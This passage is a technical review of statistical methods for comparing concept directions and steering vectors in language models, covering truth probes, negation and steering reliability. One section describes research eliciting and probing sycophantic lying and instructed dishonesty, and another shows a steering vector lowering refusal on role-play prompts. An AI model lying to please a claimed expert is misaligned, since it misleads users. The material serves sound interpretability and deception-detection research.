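The corrected cosine can exceed 1, and it is nearly useless when the reliabilities are close to zero. It also requires the noise in the two halves to be independent. If prompts from the same template appear in both halves, the template's quirks inflate the reliability, which makes the corrected cosine too low and identical directions look different. The opposite error can occur when the groups contain translations of the same prompts, because the quirks of those prompts raise the cosine between the groups. Keeping all prompts from a template,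 or all translations of an item, in the same half avoids both problems.

Another measure, the dot product (A1 − B1)·(A2 − B2), needs no division. Its expected value is the squared distance between the true slopes, so it averages zero if they are equal. In a related check alongside split-half reliability, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether projecting new patients' activations onto the difference between two estimated directions ranks the patients better than chance. If the difference is only noise, the AUROC should be near 0.5.

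Scherbakov and colleagues used split halves to test whether neighbouring concepts are distinguishable. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the warmth-coldness direction has a cosine of 0.943 with the empathy-indifference direction. They computed each concept's direction from two halves of 500 stories per pole and corrected the agreement between halves to the full sample size. They also measured each concept's cosine to its nearest neighbour across halves, so that shared noise couldn't inflate it. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

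Their data also allow a test for groups, since the stories cover five languages, ten genres and two generators (the models that wrote them). For each group, they compared the direction from that group's stories with the direction from all the others. If a group's stories are about as noisy as the whole collection, the value of 2.8 from above predicts what cosine identical directions would have:

| Group left out | Stories per pole (group, others) | Reported cosine | Expected if identical | Corrected cosine |
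|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 200, 800 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Genre | 100, 900 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Generator | 500, 500 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.87–0.88 |

The reported cosines are medians over all contrasts and groups, and the last two columns are calculated here from the published figures. Noise explains little of the disagreement, so the directions do seem to vary by group. The largest gap, about 29 degrees, is between the two generators, so which generator wrote a story mattered more than the story's language. These differences made little practical difference to detection, since the direction from the other groups still classified the left-out group's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993.

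### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test checks whether the two groups' directions differ at all. It pools the matched pairs from both groups, randomly reassigns them to two groups of the original sizes, recomputes both directions and records their cosine. Repeating this a thousand times gives the cosines to expect when group membership is irrelevant. If the cosine between the original groups' directions is lower than nearly all of these, the directions differ by more than chance.

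In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) use people's ratings of Polish, English and French words to fit directions in word embeddings for emotional qualities, such as how pleasant a word is. One test shuffles the ratings within each language to check whether two languages' directions are more similar than expected by chance. Another shuffles the language labels to check whether the directions differ. The tests are easy to confuse, but the reference cosines are near 0 in the first and near 1 in the second. Rejecting a cosine of zero shows that the languages have something in common, but not that they share a direction.

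They also report confidence intervals, such as 0.87 to 0.89 for pleasantness in English and Polish and 0.69 to 0.80 in English and French. These intervals are centred on the raw cosine and calculated in a way that keeps them from reaching 1, so an interval below 1 is not evidence of a difference. The French list had only 993 words, compared with 13,541 in English, so noise may explain part of the lower French figures.

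The shuffled groups must resemble the real ones in everything except the direction, and this can fail in at least two ways. Shuffling individual prompts instead of matched pairs mixes the group offsets into both classes at random, which lowers the reference cosines and can hide a real difference. Shuffling can also create a false difference when groups encode the concept with different strength. Suppose two groups have the same direction, with slopes of length 1 and 0.3, and 100 pairs each with noise variance 20. The estimates then have a cosine of about 0.51. After shuffling, both groups have an average slope of length 0.65, and the cosine rises to about 0.68. The test would probably reject the hypothesis of a shared direction, although the directions are identical. The corrected cosine is 1 in this example, so it is worth computing alongside the shuffle test.

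Some researchers shuffle the labels of finished directions instead of the labels of the inputs, which leaves very few possible arrangements. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) divides seven directions into sets of two and five. There are 21 ways to do this, so the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) divides six directions into two sets of three, which makes the minimum p-value 0.10. Both papers state the limit. Shuffling the labels of hundreds of prompts avoids this problem, but with enough data it will detect differences too small to matter. The corrected cosine, with an interval, is usually the more useful result.

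### Dividing up the variance

Comparing groups two at a time becomes unwieldy when there are dozens or hundreds of them. An analysis of variance instead estimates how much of the total variation is due to each factor. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this method with questions as the groups in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* ("rank-1" steering means adding a single vector). They studied 20 concepts, including "evil", "humorous" and "maritime", in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, they combined 5 pairs of contrasting system prompts with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer.

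Their basic statistic is alignment, the average cosine between all pairs of the 500 differences, measured at the last token of the prompt. Within-question similarity averages only the comparisons between different prompt pairs for the same question, which make up 0.8% of the total. Cross-question similarity averages the comparisons between different questions. Granularity is within-question similarity divided by alignment. A value well above 1 means that different prompt pairs give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from question to question.

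Granularity divides one average cosine by another, which largely cancels the noise that lowers both. Its inverse is roughly a corrected cosine between the directions of different questions. The highest granularity Robertson and colleagues report is 1.30, for "numerical" in Gemma 2 2B, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.77. By the formula for averaging in the previous section, the mean of many directions with that cosine would have a cosine of about 0.88 with each of them. The mean would then be a decent compromise, but 0.77 is probably too high because of a quirk in how granularity is defined.

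Two differences from the same question always come from different prompt pairs, but a fifth of the comparisons across questions involve the same prompt pair. If the wording of the prompts has a large effect, this raises the cross-question similarity and lowers granularity. In a simple additive model, granularity falls below 1 when the variance due to prompts is more than five times the variance due to questions. Granularity is below 1 for 21 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, including half of those in Gemma 3 27B, where "hallucinating" has the lowest value, 0.73. Low granularity may therefore mean that the direction depends heavily on the prompt, not that it is stable. Leaving out the cross-question comparisons that share a prompt pair would fix this.

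Robertson and colleagues scaled the 500 differences to length one and ran an analysis of variance, which divided their variation into parts for the question, the prompt and the interaction between them. The interaction is whatever is specific to one combination of prompt and question. Averaged over concepts, layers and models, the question accounted for 42% of the variance, the interaction for 42% and the prompt for 16%. They conclude that 42% of the variance reflects "genuinely different concept manifestations across contexts".

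That overstates the role of the questions, because an average over five noisy differences varies from question to question even if the questions have no effect. The expected share of a factor under pure noise is its share of the degrees of freedom, and the questions have 99 of the 499. The standard random-effects correction compares each factor's variation per degree of freedom with that of the interaction. Applying it to the averaged shares gives:

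| Source of variation | Degrees of freedom | Share under pure noise | Reported share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 99 | 20% | 42% | 30% |
| Prompt | 4 | 1% | 16% | 19% |
| Interaction | 396 | 79% | 42% | 51% |

The question effect is real, since the variation per degree of freedom is four times as large for questions as for the interaction. But the effect is closer to 30% than to 42%, and ideally one would make the correction separately for each concept and layer. The interaction is harder to interpret because there is only one difference for each combination of prompt and question, so a systematic interaction can't be distinguished from chance features of a single answer. Several paraphrases of each question would help separate the two.

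The shares also don't measure how large the total variation around the mean direction is. A concept whose differences nearly all agree could have the same 42% share as one whose differences point in widely different directions. Judging a pooled direction requires the variance between groups relative to the squared length of the shared direction, which the corrected cosine captures. The shares also come from activations averaged over the response, while granularity comes from the end of the prompt, so neither result directly explains the other.

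Robertson and colleagues found that ranking concepts by question share gives similar orders in different models, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87. They take this as evidence that the share is a property of the concept. It could also be a property of the question lists, if every model received the same ones.

### Is a good single vector merely hard to find?

Robertson and colleagues argue that researchers too often blame the single vector when steering fails. Most evaluations use one layer and one steering strength for all concepts, but the best layer and strength differ between concepts, so a poor result may mean only that nobody tried the right setting. In their view, a useful single vector often exists, and the obstacle is the effort of finding the right layer and strength for it.

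A test of this used searches over layers and strengths, with 50 trials per search. A language model scored each setting from 0 to 100 for how strongly the answers expressed the concept and for how coherent they were, and the utility is the average of the two scores. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment reduced the trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility from 13.7 to 8.2 on average, and the best utility hardly changed. Alignment therefore helps find a good layer, although the restriction noticeably hurt results for 8 of the 60 combinations.

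The results for Gemma 3 27B support the argument well. The best vectors had an average utility of 87, compared with 86 for giving the model the concept's system prompts, and no concept fell more than 6 points short of its prompts. The results for the other two models support it less well. A coherent answer that ignores the concept scores about 50, so the best results for "evil", 55 in Gemma 2 2B and 60 in Llama 3.3 70B, are not much better than no steering. Seven of the 60 combinations stayed below 65. Either no good single vector exists for these or the search failed to find one.

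The test makes single vectors look better than they are. The search picked the best setting using the same 100 questions used to compute the reported score, which inflates that score. The score is also an average, so a vector could fail badly on a minority of questions and still score well.

Granularity is supposed to predict which concepts are difficult. The abstract reports Pearson correlations of 0.44 with the number of trials and −0.46 with the best utility, while the body reports Spearman (rank) correlations of 0.37 and −0.46. The body also attributes the −0.46 to the 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B and the 0.37 to Llama 3.3 70B, but the p-values reported with them fit 60 data points, not 20. An appendix confirms that the −0.46 comes from pooling all three models.

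The Pearson correlation between granularity and utility, calculated from the paper's tables, is −0.46 for the pooled data, −0.17 for Gemma 3 27B, −0.46 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.52 for Gemma 2 2B. After subtracting each model's averages, the combined correlation is −0.37. Part of the pooled correlation is therefore a composition effect, as described in the previous section, because Gemma 3 27B has the lowest average granularity and the highest average utility. Within models, granularity accounts for about 14% of the variance in utility, which is too little to predict whether a concept will steer well.

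The researchers also tried to build better single vectors for eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B. Giving more weight to consistent prompts raised utility by only 0.1 points, and the new vector had a cosine above 0.99 with the old one. Dropping the least consistent prompt lowered utility by 0.7 points. Using the main direction along which the questions differ lowered it by 18.8 points. The researchers conclude that no single vector can overcome the question effect.

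The three failed attempts don't rule out a better single vector. The first two adjusted the prompts but not the questions, and the first barely changed the vector. In the third, the researchers subtracted the average over questions before looking for a direction, which removed what the questions have in common. The result was nearly perpendicular to the original vector, and there was little reason to expect it to produce the concept. None of the attempts gave more weight to the questions on which the vector worked worst, as the worst-group direction from the previous section would, or trained a vector directly on the model's behaviour. The possibility of a better single vector favours the paper's main argument.

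### How context moves a concept

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, study a related kind of variation in 23 models from six families. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral template, "Thinking of the following concept:", and into five others, including templates about the word's category and the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is its activation in one of these five contexts minus its activation in the neutral one. They found that displacements differed in direction and size from word to word. The first principal component, the direction along which the displacements vary most, explained only 7–15% of their variance, a range that an appendix attributes to four of the models.

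They infer from principal component analysis that no single direction dominates, but that method first subtracts the average displacement. If every word moved the same long distance in the same direction, plus a little random scatter, the first component could still explain only a few per cent of the variance. The average squared angle between each displacement and the mean direction is more informative. It ranges from 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians, which corresponds to typical angles of 38 to 50 degrees, compared with about 90 for unrelated directions. The displacements therefore have a cosine of roughly 0.65 to 0.79 with a common direction, so they are substantially but far from perfectly aligned.

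Each word appears only once in each template, so the differences can't be checked by comparing split halves, but other evidence suggests they aren't just noise. Displacements of concrete words such as "carpet" stay closer to the common direction than those of abstract words such as "belief", with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and the angle from that direction. Words with many close neighbours in meaning also move less. Hu and colleagues used the similarities among displacements in one model to predict displacements of new words in another, more accurately than shuffled similarities did. However, all the models received the same templates, so some of the agreement between them may come from the templates' wording.

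A displacement compares the same word in two contexts, whereas β_g compares inputs with and without a concept in the same context, so a displacement is not a within-group concept direction. The two can be related by treating each context as a group in which some words express a concept, such as danger, and others don't. The change in β between the two contexts then equals the average displacement of the dangerous words minus that of the harmless words. If context moves both sets equally on average, only the offset changes and the concept direction stays the same, however widely the individual words scatter. Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the two sets move differently on average.

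## Does truth have one direction or one for each kind of statement?

Truth is the best-studied concept whose direction depends on the group. A truth direction is a vector that separates the activations of true statements from those of false ones. In some experiments a single vector works across many topics, but in others it fails or reverses true and false on a new kind of statement. The simplest failure involves negation, where the two groups are sentences with and without the word "not".

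### Negation

In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure the same year in *Truth is Universal*. They code truth as τ = +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and polarity as p = +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Their model of an activation is

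h = μ + τt_G + τpt_P + noise

where μ is the mean activation of statements with the same topic and polarity. The general truth direction t_G has the same effect in both polarities, and the effect of the polarity direction t_P changes sign under negation. Going from false to true therefore moves the activation by 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the directions, so we can drop it:

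β_aff = t_G + t_P

β_neg = t_G − t_P

This is the slope model from the earlier sections, with two groups. It can fit any two slopes, because t_G is half their sum and t_P is half their difference. The equation is testable only when the same two vectors have to fit many topics.

The offsets μ, rather than t_P, capture the difference between affirmative and negated sentences, despite t_P's name. The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 whenever the city and the country don't belong together. A natural interpretation is that t_P represents whether the words match, before the model accounts for the "not".

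A direction w trained on affirmative statements reverses on negated ones if w·(t_G − t_P) is negative. For a difference in means, w is t_G + t_P, so the dot product is |t_G|² − |t_P|², and the direction reverses exactly when t_P is longer than t_G. The same rule holds for a covariance-adjusted probe if we measure both lengths in units of the noise.

Vicidomini's *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured both slopes in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found a cosine of −0.415 between them. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which it ranked almost entirely backwards. t_G had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. If the two slopes are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, and t_G lies 57 degrees from each slope. A common direction can therefore work well even when the groups' directions are more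 than 90 degrees apart. Two slopes lack a common direction only if they are exactly opposite, by the convex-hull condition from the section on pooled directions.

The relative lengths of t_G and t_P also determine which direction an unsupervised method finds. Vicidomini pooled true-minus-false differences from both polarities and used a singular value decomposition to find the line along which they extend furthest. For balanced data without noise, and with t_G and t_P perpendicular, that line follows the longer vector. Vicidomini's direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The plain average of the same differences would have been t_G. Two common ways to compute a pooled direction can give nearly perpendicular results on the same balanced data, and here only the average detects truth in both polarities.

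Whether t_G or t_P is longer depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it became accurate only in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, and by layer 16 t_G explained more. These results fit both the rule about lengths and the idea that the model first detects whether the words match and then applies the negation.

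Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 is a transitional stage, not a universal property of truth. The depth of the transition evidently varies, since t_P still dominated at layer 14 of 28 in Vicidomini's model. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, t_G perfectly separated true from false statements within each polarity at layer 49.

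Training on both polarities also produces probes that work on new topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on affirmative and negated statements about cities, then tested them on negated statements about Spanish translations. The probes were 96% and 99% accurate for two model sizes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with a classifier that used only the wording and was 50% accurate, so the probes must have used something beyond wording.

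### Harder statements and different prompts

A truth probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-step sums also worked on statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 across plain, negated and combined statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly reports that probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or".

Probes transferred poorly when the task required counting. One task uses claims that exactly two of the listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Performance fell as soon as the lists grew from two cities to three. A two-city claim can often be checked without counting, so the model may represent the result of a real count along another direction. The model may also often get the count wrong,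 in which case its activations would contain little information about whether the claim is true. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer the questions, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

The prompt also changed the directions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for the bare statement. This probably has more to do with where they read the activation than with the question, because the probes were highly aligned with the original ones when the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer:". The question did improve transfer from arithmetic to facts, but unrelated instructions of the same length did not.

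Vicidomini looked for differences between kinds of fact. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.792 on statements from CounterFact, a dataset of factual relations, and a full linear probe had 0.854. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the single direction had 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the wider gap to using one direction for different kinds of fact. But the single direction reached only 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone, so TruthfulQA itself, rather than the mixing, may explain much of the gap.

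The stronger evidence comes from comparing separate directions for 33 CounterFact relations, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer, in 14 small models. The pattern of cosines between relations was similar in every pair of models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correction for noise. Noise wouldn't produce the same pattern in different models, so the slopes do vary by relation. An earlier analysis of eight relations showed that a pooled direction can point the wrong way for some of them. The pooled direction had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for continents, which pointed the opposite way from the directions for languages. However, that analysis used activations at the answer word, so its directions partly represent particular words.

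### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran the broadest comparison, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has
- empirical, such as the capital of France
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring
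- ethical, such as whether an action was wrong

The researchers added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. In the honest cases, the expert favoured the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted a true statement as the lie.

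Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five truth types, which means it usually scored false statements higher than true ones. That makes sense if the probe partly represents literal truth, because its training labels are the reverse of literal truth.

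The researchers then trained one probe on all the data, including three existing tests of deception. It did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. The failed transfer between ordinary statements and sycophantic lies therefore doesn't rule out a direction that works for both. Each individual probe was fitted only to its own data, so its training didn't favour a direction that also worked on other data.

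The joint probe could succeed even if the model had no shared representation of truth, because a probe can combine separate signals if each one is strong. Suppose ten datasets have truth directions at right angles to one another. In each dataset, the class means are ten standard deviations apart, and the noise is the same in all directions. A probe trained on one dataset has an AUROC of 0.50 on the others. But the average of the ten directions has a cosine of 0.32 with each of them, so the class means are 3.2 standard deviations apart along it, and its AUROC is 0.99 on all ten datasets.

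To match the labels in the expectation-inverted data, the joint probe has to score a false statement as "honest" when the prompt calls for falsehoods, so it can't be detecting literal truth alone.

Sycophantic lies were less separate in base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. Probes trained on all the truth types except the ethical one had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is only correlational, and in the Qwen models the change appeared only with more strongly regularised probes.

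### Why Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer

Probes that transferred well to each other often had an ordinary cosine near zero. The one from definitional to empirical truth, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99. Ying and colleagues therefore compared probes with the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(u, w) = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu × wᵀΣw)

Here u and w are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, with true and false examples pooled. The quantity uᵀΣw is the covariance between the probes' scores, u·h and w·h, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between those scores on the test data.

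Ordinary cosine can be misleading because it counts weights on directions in which the activations barely vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the activations have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.0001 in the second, with no correlation. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is 0.995, because the second coordinate hardly affects either probe's score.

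Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between a transferred probe and the target dataset's own probe explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the result to three models and 24 datasets, including ones on gender and sentiment. Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in every condition, while ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

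They also derived the relationship. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores on the transferred probe, in standard deviations. If the classes are balanced and the scores are bell-shaped, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the target's own probe separates the classes almost perfectly, then

Mahalanobis cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

Both curves level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. When s is 1, the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. When s is 2, they are 0.71 and 0.92.

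The formula s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true labels, because the scores of an almost perfect probe are practically the labels. In these experiments, the Mahalanobis cosine and the AUROC therefore both measure how well the transferred probe separates the target's classes. The high R² is good evidence against relying on ordinary cosine, but it doesn't explain why some kinds of truth share a direction. Computing the Mahalanobis cosine also requires labelled data from the target, which would be enough to measure the AUROC directly.

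The relationship is weaker for other kinds of probe. When a difference in means replaced the target's logistic probe, the R² fell to 0.79.

### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. To find both, they used stratified INLP, a version of iterative nullspace projection. Iterative nullspace projection trains a probe, removes the component of every activation along the probe's direction, and trains a new probe on what remains. The stratified version first does this with all the datasets together, which gives the general directions. It then removes directions shared by smaller sets of datasets, and finally trains probes on each dataset separately.

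The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about concealing insider trading. The next four also did well across the datasets. The directions found last were accurate on their own dataset and mostly near chance on the others. The model's activations therefore contain some information about truth that is useful for only one kind of statement, even though ordinary probes for most kinds transfer well to other kinds.

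The number of directions is harder to interpret, because removing a logistic probe's direction usually leaves part of the difference between the class means. In the neuroimaging example from the first section, the means differ by (3, 0) and the best classifier has weights (1, 2). Removing the direction (1, 2) leaves a difference of (2.4, −1.2), and a second probe along that difference has an AUROC of 0.97. The method finds two perpendicular directions even though the class means differ along only one line, so five general directions may not be five separate representations of truth.

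Another experiment used LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a given label. After the researchers erased one truth type, probes for that type fell to chance, but probes for the other types still worked on their own data. Some of these probes now transferred to certain types but failed on others. This suggests that many directions are shared by several kinds of truth but not all.

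### Detecting truth without steering towards it

The general direction was a good detector, but it did not steer the model towards correct answers. Ying and colleagues tested steering in Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

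The domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which multiplies the odds by 0.93. The changes were about +0.10 and −0.11 on the questions where the model already favoured the correct answer most strongly, and close to zero where it initially favoured the wrong answer. The helpful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely.

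These effects are small and come from one model, one layer and one steering strength. The test also favoured directions from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, whose training data included sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, only some of which influence the model's answers.

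The vectors may also have steered poorly because they were classifier weights. Sadeghi and Becker found that vectors optimised for detecting truth steered much less effectively than the difference in means. A fairer test would steer with each dataset's difference in means and with the balanced average of those differences, at several strengths. The existing result shows that a direction can detect truth in every group without being useful for steering, but it doesn't show that steering requires a separate direction for each kind of truth.

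### One notion of truth or several?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that models have several incompatible "geometries of truth". They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two sets of trivia questions, but mostly failed on dissimilar ones. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh gave much worse results than training on the seventh itself. Even the best weighted sum of the other six probes did worse than a probe trained on the seventh.

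Some of their evidence is weak. They rely on ordinary cosines between probes, which were mostly below 0.5, but a cosine can be low even when two probes give almost the same scores. They also found that probes restricted to a few coordinates rarely used the same ones, but different coordinates can carry the same information. The correctness of a model's own answer may also be a different concept from the truth of a given statement. A probe for correctness could, for instance, detect the model's confidence or the difficulty of the question.

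Their most informative result comes from training one probe on all seven datasets. It did only slightly worse than the specialised probes, so one direction worked reasonably well for every task. But adding up the seven separate probes worked about equally well. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions are nearly perpendicular, as in the example of ten unrelated slopes above. Separate notions of truth would therefore also produce the joint success that Ying and colleagues cite as evidence for general truth directions.

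The spectrum hypothesis is compatible with most of these findings, partly because it allows almost any mixture of shared and specific directions. It doesn't specify how large the shared part is. The shared part is large for simple factual statements, whether affirmative or negated, and the transfer among the five truth types suggests that it is large for those types too. The evidence for a shared part is much weaker for sycophantic lies.

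Training on a growing number of kinds of statement and testing on a new kind would help to measure how much their truth directions share. If the directions are perpendicular, adding training datasets never helps with a new kind. If the direction vectors are equally long and every pair has a cosine of 0.2, the cosine between the average training vector and a new one rises from 0.20 with one training dataset to 0.43 with forty, so transfer should improve towards a limit. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to new tasks. This favours a shared component, although a large collection is also more likely to contain something similar to the test task.

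Researchers could also estimate the shared part directly from the noise-corrected cosines between the datasets' differences in means. Probe weights are less suitable because they also depend on the noise.

A simpler experiment would test the truth probes on right and wrong multiple-choice answers, without an expert's opinion in the prompt. The sycophancy data are answers to multiple-choice questions, while most of the truth types are plain factual statements, so the failed transfer could come from the format rather than from sycophancy. If the probes also failed on this test, the format would be at least partly responsible. If they succeeded, the model would probably be representing sycophantic lies differently from ordinary errors.

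## What does a single steering vector do to mixed inputs?

Adding a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, but the effect on behaviour varies because later layers respond differently to different inputs. A vector that works on average can therefore have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

### Average and individual effects

Let s(h) be a score for the behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing, and let e be one input's effect direction, the gradient of s at that input's activation. For a small push,

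s(h + αv) − s(h) ≈ α v·e

The steering vector v is the same for every input, but the effect direction e varies. The average change over many inputs is α times the dot product of v with the mean effect direction. This average can be positive even when the average for one group is negative.

In the running example, balanced data gave the pooled direction (1.5, 0.5). Suppose the effect directions average (0.7, −0.1) for plain prompts and (−0.6, 0.8) for role-play prompts. Adding the pooled direction once then changes the log-odds of refusing by +1 on plain prompts and by −0.5 on role-play prompts. If 70% of the prompts are plain, the average change is +0.55. Someone who saw only this average would conclude that the vector works, although it makes the model less likely to refuse role-play requests. Adding the role-play group's own direction, (1, 1), would raise the log-odds of refusing those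 requests by 0.2.

Effects also vary within groups. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, 16% of plain prompts and 69% of role-play prompts move the wrong way, or 32% overall, which researchers call anti-steering. A single group of normally distributed effects with the same overall mean (0.55) and standard deviation (1.21) would have nearly the same share, 33%. We therefore can't tell from the share of anti-steered inputs whether the inputs fall into groups.

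The formula also doesn't contain the within-group direction β_g, and groups with the same β_g can still have different effect directions. Anti-steering therefore supports the claim that within-group directions differ only if the reversals follow group membership and each group's own direction works better than the pooled one where they occur.

The approximation can be quite accurate at ordinary steering strengths. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and observed effects at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times the difference in means, and found average correlations of 0.83 to 0.96. The approximation becomes less accurate where the score curves sharply. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured the curvature in 36 combinations of model, task and layer. The most curved direction was between 50 and 3,727 times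 as curved as the least curved one, so a push that is small enough for the approximation to hold in one direction can be too large in another.

### How often steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report steering effects for individual inputs. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, they added the vector at seven multiples from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the difference in logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) between the intended answer and the other answer. A question's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these differences as the multiple increases, and a negative slope means anti-steering.

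Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In many of the least steerable datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steered. A random vector would also anti-steer about half of the questions, so a share near 50% means that the vector has no consistent effect. A question counts as anti-steered whether its negative slope is tiny or large.

The shape of the distribution is more informative than the share because the effects in some datasets formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, as a mixture of groups would produce. The known groups differed in superficial features, namely the split between A and B described earlier and whether the intended answer was Yes or No. These two features explained much of the variance in some datasets and little in others. Which letter worked better depended on the dataset, while Yes was usually easier to steer towards than No. Steerability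 was similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets, so much of the problem lies in the datasets or in something that both models learned.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training data that predict when steering fails. They built a vector for each of 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 more. The vectors anti-steered about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering effects tended to be larger, and anti-steering rarer, when the individual activation differences had a higher average cosine with the steering vector. The same was true when the vector better separated positive from negative examples, measured as the gap between their means relative to their spread.

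Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single vector is too simple to approximate behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. This may be right, but noise also lowers the agreement between activation differences, even when they share one true direction. A weakly encoded behaviour would show low agreement and poor separation, and probably small steering effects, even if the direction were the same in every group. If the directions do differ between groups, activation differences should agree more within a group than across groups, which an average over the whole dataset can't show.

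Braun and colleagues also built vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they contained an answer, an instruction and worked examples. Vectors built from the same questions but different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Noise can't explain such low values, since two vectors of the same type had a cosine above 0.99 once each was built from a few hundred examples. But the vectors had similar average effects when applied to test questions in a common format.

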